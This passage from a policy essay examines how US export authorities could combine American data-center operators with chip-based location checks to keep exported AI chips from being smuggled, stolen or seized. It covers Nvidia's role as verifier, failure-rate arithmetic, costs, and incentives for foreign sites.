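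This suggests that BIS could be strict about who stores the most valuable models while letting more companies run chips for ordinary customers. None of the three designs makes this distinction.

### Nvidia as gatekeeper

Location checks could help smaller and foreign companies compete. If Nscale could prove to BIS that its chips were still in Johor, BIS would have less reason to care that the company is based in London. Nvidia's software for this is free, so even a company with 1,000 chips could use it. That company would still have to pay for guards and customer checks, which the chips cannot replace.

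But the checks would give more power to the company that runs them, which for now is Nvidia. It had more than 80 percent of the GPU market in early 2025, according to Fortune. Nvidia also decides which cloud companies become official partners. A neocloud that failed a check because of a software error could lose access to new chips and would have to ask Nvidia, its supplier, to correct the mistake.

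Nvidia also owns shares in CoreWeave, which competes with the foreign neoclouds that will have to install Nvidia's software. CoreWeave is exempt from that requirement because it is American. This gives Nvidia a conflict of interest, but it is not evidence that Nvidia has misused the checks.

Nvidia would find it much easier to be strict with a small customer than with a large one, because accusing Microsoft of hiding chips could cost it billions of dollars, while dropping a startup in Jakarta would cost it very little. Its four or five largest customers provided about half of its data center revenue from 2024 to 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. But Amazon and Google design their own AI chips and could buy fewer from Nvidia, so Nvidia also has a reason to keep the neoclouds in business.

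A rule that accepted only Nvidia's software would also make it harder for other chip makers to sell abroad. TelecomTV reports that Google now sells its chips to other data center operators. If each manufacturer ran its own checks, Google would verify its own data centers and those of its competitors.

New chip designers already face obstacles under the November rule. Holland & Knight notes that designers based in Israel, for example, cannot qualify as "authorized" and will face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them. A requirement to build location checks into chips would add another obstacle.

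BIS could limit Nvidia's power by publishing a common format for the chips' signed responses and having an independent body run the servers that check them. Manufacturers would still issue the certificates, but a neocloud could appeal a failed check to someone other than its supplier. A new chip designer would also know what its chips had to do before it paid to make them.

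## Using operator control and chip checks together

So far, the United States has mostly applied the two safeguards to different companies. In Malaysia, BIS lets American operators receive chips without an export license, while Nvidia requires only neoclouds based outside the United States to use its location software. As of early December 2026, no US rule in force requires a data center to have both an American operator and chips that report to someone outside the company.

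Researchers who study verification mostly recommend overlapping checks. Avellar and Grunewald suggest running timed location checks continuously and following up odd results with a video inspection or a visit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and four of those also include verification built into the chips. The proposals are for treaties between governments that distrust each other, so they are stricter than anything BIS is likely to ask of Microsoft. But BIS has a similar problem when its only evidence about a site comes from the company that runs it.

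### Location, user and use

Avellar and Grunewald group their checks by what they are meant to establish: where the chips are, who has access to them and what the chips are doing. They included only methods they thought could be in place within about a year.

| What to establish | Main checks | Who would carry them out | Highest rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Timed responses, inspections and returns of single chips at short notice | The chip maker would provide the firmware and servers, and BIS or accredited auditors would inspect | High |
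| User | Research into a buyer's owners, and audits of that research | The exporter or an auditor would do the research, and BIS would review risky cases | Medium |
| Use | Comparing a customer's business with its declared use, and adding up the computing power it received | Auditors would make the comparison, and the cloud company would add up the computing power | Medium |

Only location checks receive a high rating, which means that even a state-backed buyer would find them hard to evade. Chips provide the least evidence about who uses them and for what. Those checks depend on the operator's records, so that is where a trustworthy operator is most useful.

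Ansari reports that software has recognized AI training with 95 percent accuracy from the kind of readings an operator has, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to disguise their work.

Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely partly on trusting the exporter or the owner of the chips. In their version of the location check, BIS would ask the exporter or user to have the chips contact the nearest server. An owner would then know when a check was coming and could prepare an excuse for a missing chip. The check would be safer if an outside verifier challenged the chips directly, at times the owner could not predict.

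### A combined scheme, from delivery to disposal

Suppose Microsoft installs 10,000 new Nvidia chips in a leased building in Johor. A combined scheme could work as follows (the deadlines are illustrative).

Before shipping the chips, Nvidia would give BIS their serial numbers and public keys, and Microsoft would declare the building where it planned to install them. BIS would put this information in a registry. Because the serial numbers would come from Nvidia, Microsoft could not hide a chip by leaving it off its own inventory. According to Rehman, the version of the Chip Security Act that the House committee passed would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep records of each chip's location and user.

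The chips cannot respond to a challenge while in crates, so BIS would set a deadline, perhaps 45 days after shipping, for each one to send its first signed response from Johor. If thieves stole chips on the way, BIS would find out by then even if nobody reported the theft.

Once the chips were running, the verifier would challenge each one at least once a day through servers near Johor. Microsoft and BIS would receive the results at the same time, so nobody at Microsoft could delete a failed check before BIS saw it.

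A few times a year, inspectors would arrive at short notice with a random list of serial numbers. They would find each chip, ask the verifier to challenge it, then switch off its server and ask for another challenge. If the verifier still got a valid response, someone must have copied the chip's secret key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies theft of this key as the main security problem for location checks, and inspectors could check for it without taking the chip to a laboratory.

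Microsoft would report twice a year how much computing each large customer had done. Avellar and Grunewald calculate this by multiplying a chip's top speed by the number of chips, the seconds they were active and the share of that speed the customer used. A customer using 700 H100s at 40 percent of their top speed for six months would perform about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly an eighth of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3.1 model. The customer would never exceed the limit in BIS's November rule. To catch a customer that splits its work between Microsoft and Oracle, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

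A broken or outdated chip would stay in the registry until Nvidia or an approved recycler confirmed receiving it. To move a chip to Kuala Lumpur, Microsoft would first declare the new site, and the chip would then have to respond from there by a set date.

The scheme would cover only registered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. BIS could ask those owners to register their chips, but smugglers would not comply. Satellites may also miss data centers smaller than about 10 megawatts, which is enough to power roughly 10,000 H100s.

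### When a chip does not respond

BIS should decide in advance what happens when a chip misses a check, so that an operator cannot negotiate each case. For example:

1. During the first day, the verifier keeps trying. The chip may be restarting or have a network fault.
2. After three days, Microsoft must explain the silence, and the verifier compares the explanation with the repair records.
3. After two weeks, Microsoft must show the chip to an auditor on live video or prove that Nvidia has received it.
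4. After 30 days, BIS inspects the site and blocks new shipments to it until Microsoft accounts for the chip.

The committee's version of the Chip Security Act takes a similar approach. It would require a report to BIS whenever a security mechanism cannot confirm, after a "reasonable time" for checks and repairs, that a chip is still where it should be. The Commerce Department would decide how long that is. A longer limit would reduce false alarms but give smugglers more time.

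Most false alarms should be easy to resolve. If one chip in 1,000 missed its check each day for an innocent reason, the Johor building would produce about 3,650 alarms a year. The verifier could presumably clear nearly all of them by repeating the check. At the failure rate Avellar and Grunewald cite, about 45 chips would break each year. Microsoft could return these to Nvidia, and BIS would need to see only the receipts. With a million chips abroad, BIS could expect about 4,500 broken chips a year, far too many for its inspectors to visit each one.

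If all 10,000 chips stopped responding at once, the cause could be a cut cable or a seizure of the chips. The verifier could not tell which, but Microsoft's staff might know. The scheme should therefore require Microsoft to call BIS within an hour, rather than waiting three days as it would for a single chip.

BIS could find a missing chip this way but could not stop it from working. Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a usage license before they connect, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Adding usage licenses would make false alarms much more serious, so a person should review a missed check before the issuer refuses to renew a license because of it.

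### What each safeguard adds

The table compares how the safeguards address the five ways of losing control of exported chips. "Chip checks" means attestation and location verification, and excludes usage licenses because no chip on the market has them.

| Loss | American operator alone | Chip checks alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of chips | A dishonest technician can falsify the repair records | A silent chip may be stolen or just broken | The outside check can expose a false repair record |
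| Rental to a forbidden customer | The operator can investigate customers but profits from renting to them | The chips pass because they have not moved | The government still depends on the operator and its auditors |
| Theft of a model | An administrator who should prevent copying may be the thief | Nobody is watching the network for unusual copying | The operator watches the network while the developer controls the encryption key |
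| Seizure by the host government | The operator can suspend accounts but leaves working chips behind | The chips pass as long as they stay in the country | The operator can report the seizure, and location checks may show if chips later leave |
| Destruction | The operator must search the wreckage for every chip | A burned chip and a looted one both go silent | The operator can match the wreckage with the list of silent chips |

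The combination helps most against removal and model theft. It adds almost nothing against secret rentals. To detect those, BIS would need a different second check, such as an audit of the operator's billing records.

### Why the checks must fail separately

Suppose an American operator alone would miss 10 percent of attempts to remove chips, and the chip check alone would miss 20 percent. These numbers are invented, because nobody has measured either rate. If the two fail independently, both miss only 2 percent of attempts:

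0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02

Now suppose that in 5 percent of attempts, one insider can defeat both checks. This might be an administrator who can edit the inventory and also controls the computer that forwards the chips' responses. If the original rates apply to the other 95 percent of attempts, the share missed is:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.02) = 0.069

That is about 7 percent, more than three times as many as before. Improving the chip check so that it missed 10 percent instead of 20 would reduce the total only to about 6 percent. Halving the number of cases in which an insider can defeat both checks would instead reduce it to about 4.5 percent.

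The 2 percent figure also assumes that BIS investigates when either check gives a warning. If BIS waited for both, it would catch only the attempts that both checks detected and miss 28 percent (1 − 0.90 × 0.80). BIS might wait to avoid false alarms, but it would then miss more attempts than with either check alone. It should respond to every warning, starting with a step as simple as another challenge.

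The keys should therefore stay inside the chips, someone outside the operator should run the verifier, and the alarm should go directly to BIS, so that the operator does not control all three.

Congress could accidentally create two checks that both depend on the operator. A July 2025 draft of the Chip Security Act, filed with the House Rules Committee, lists certifications by a company headquartered in the United States as one kind of chip security mechanism. In May 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (2026), which estimates the cost of bills, still included "legal attestations", which are statements signed by people, among the possible mechanisms. If the Commerce Department accepted Microsoft's statement about its own data center, BIS would have a second document from the same source.

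### Who should run the verifier

Microsoft could run a verifier cheaply because it already monitors its servers, and it would know immediately whether a chip that wasn't responding was under repair. But a verifier run by Microsoft would fail in exactly the cases where its staff were dishonest or hackers had broken into its network. Microsoft should still run checks for its own purposes, but BIS should not count them as the second safeguard.

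Nvidia is the easiest choice for now. Avellar and Grunewald expect chip makers to set up the servers, and Nvidia already has the software. It also plans to check customers' sites after delivery and has created a chief compliance officer position that reports to its chief executive and board, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

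Because Nvidia is a separate company, a dishonest Microsoft technician could not easily defeat its checks. But Nvidia has its own conflict of interest, and an intruder in its systems could hide missing chips at every site at once.

BIS has the legal power to act on an alarm and can compare the results with export records. It earns no money from chip sales, although an administration that wants to promote American technology might prefer not to find problems. BIS's outdated technology makes it a poor choice to run a service that checks a million chips a day, and foreign customers may not want a US agency's servers contacting their chips.

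An independent body could run the servers for every chip maker and operator. Foreign companies might trust it more than BIS, and it would have no reason to protect Nvidia's sales. But no such body exists, and it would need reliable funding and skilled staff.

Ideally, chip makers would eventually issue the certificates, an independent body would run the servers, and BIS would receive the alarms. Until then, Nvidia could run the servers as long as BIS received every raw result, including passes. To test the arrangement, BIS could switch off ten chips during an inspection, without telling the verifier, and see whether the alarms arrived.

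### Cost and lost customers

The location checks would be cheap. If companies abroad had 500,000 registered chips, the server network that Avellar and Grunewald describe would cost $5 to $25 per chip per year. At $3 an hour, $25 would rent an H100 for about eight hours. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology also found this type of check to be the cheapest way to meet the proposed law.

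These figures leave out the registry, the inspections and the staff who would follow up alarms. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Chip Security Act would cost the government about $12 million over the years it examined, if Congress provided the money. It expected companies' costs to stay below the legal threshold for an expensive mandate, roughly $200 million a year. But the Commerce Department could satisfy the bill in several ways, so the estimate does not show what the full scheme in Johor would cost.

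Opponents worry more about losing customers. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman compares the Chip Security Act and two related bills with a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts, so buyers could avoid the rules. He fears that chip buyers will also turn to non-American products, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

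The satellite case is a good warning, but putting a product under the same rules as missiles is a much heavier burden than requiring a chip to respond to a server. Huawei's figure covers sales inside China, where US rules already block Nvidia's best chips, so it is weak evidence of what an Emirati or Malaysian buyer would do. The objection is stronger against the full combination, because a buyer who would accept either an American operator or regular inspections might not accept the two together.

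### If the host country refuses

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often make up for immature technology. For example, inspectors can count old A100s that do not support location checks. Location checks can also partly replace inspections, which a host government might not allow US inspectors to carry out in its data centers, because the checks need no visit and may reveal only roughly where a chip is.

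BIS could therefore give a host country some choice. If Malaysia refused inspectors, BIS could require more frequent chip checks and ask an auditor from a third country to visit instead. But without any visits, nobody could switch off a server to look for a copied key. BIS should treat a site that allows no visits as having one safeguard rather than two, however often its chips respond.

Giving the host country the same location results that BIS receives would also help. Malaysia has its own reasons to find smugglers, and it could see exactly what Washington was learning about its data centers.

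### Better terms for sites that accept both

The United States could reward companies and countries that accept both safeguards. The Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as introduced, suggests in its findings that security mechanisms could allow "streamlined and larger shipments" to more international partners, but it does not promise them to any buyer.

BIS could, for example, require a separate export license for each shipment to a site with neither safeguard, grant an annual license to a site with one, and give a site with both permission for three years. A site that hid a missing chip would lose these easier terms. Foreign companies such as Nebius would have a good reason to join, because they do not have the American companies' exemption.

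BIS has much less to offer Microsoft, which already has its exemption in Malaysia and a place on the UAE list with no expiry date. BIS would have to make those privileges conditional on chip checks. The Malaysian exemption already depends on monthly reports from the exporter, as Morrison Foerster notes, and BIS could also require signed responses from the chips.

Larger shipments are a riskier reward for passing checks than faster approval. Good location checks and a reliable operator make smuggling less likely, but neither can stop a host government from seizing the site by force. If BIS let a site grow from 20,000 chips to 100,000 because it had passed every check, the government could seize five times as much computing power. BIS should therefore base a site's maximum size on how much computing power the United States could tolerate losing there, and use the checks to decide how quickly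 the operator can reach that size.
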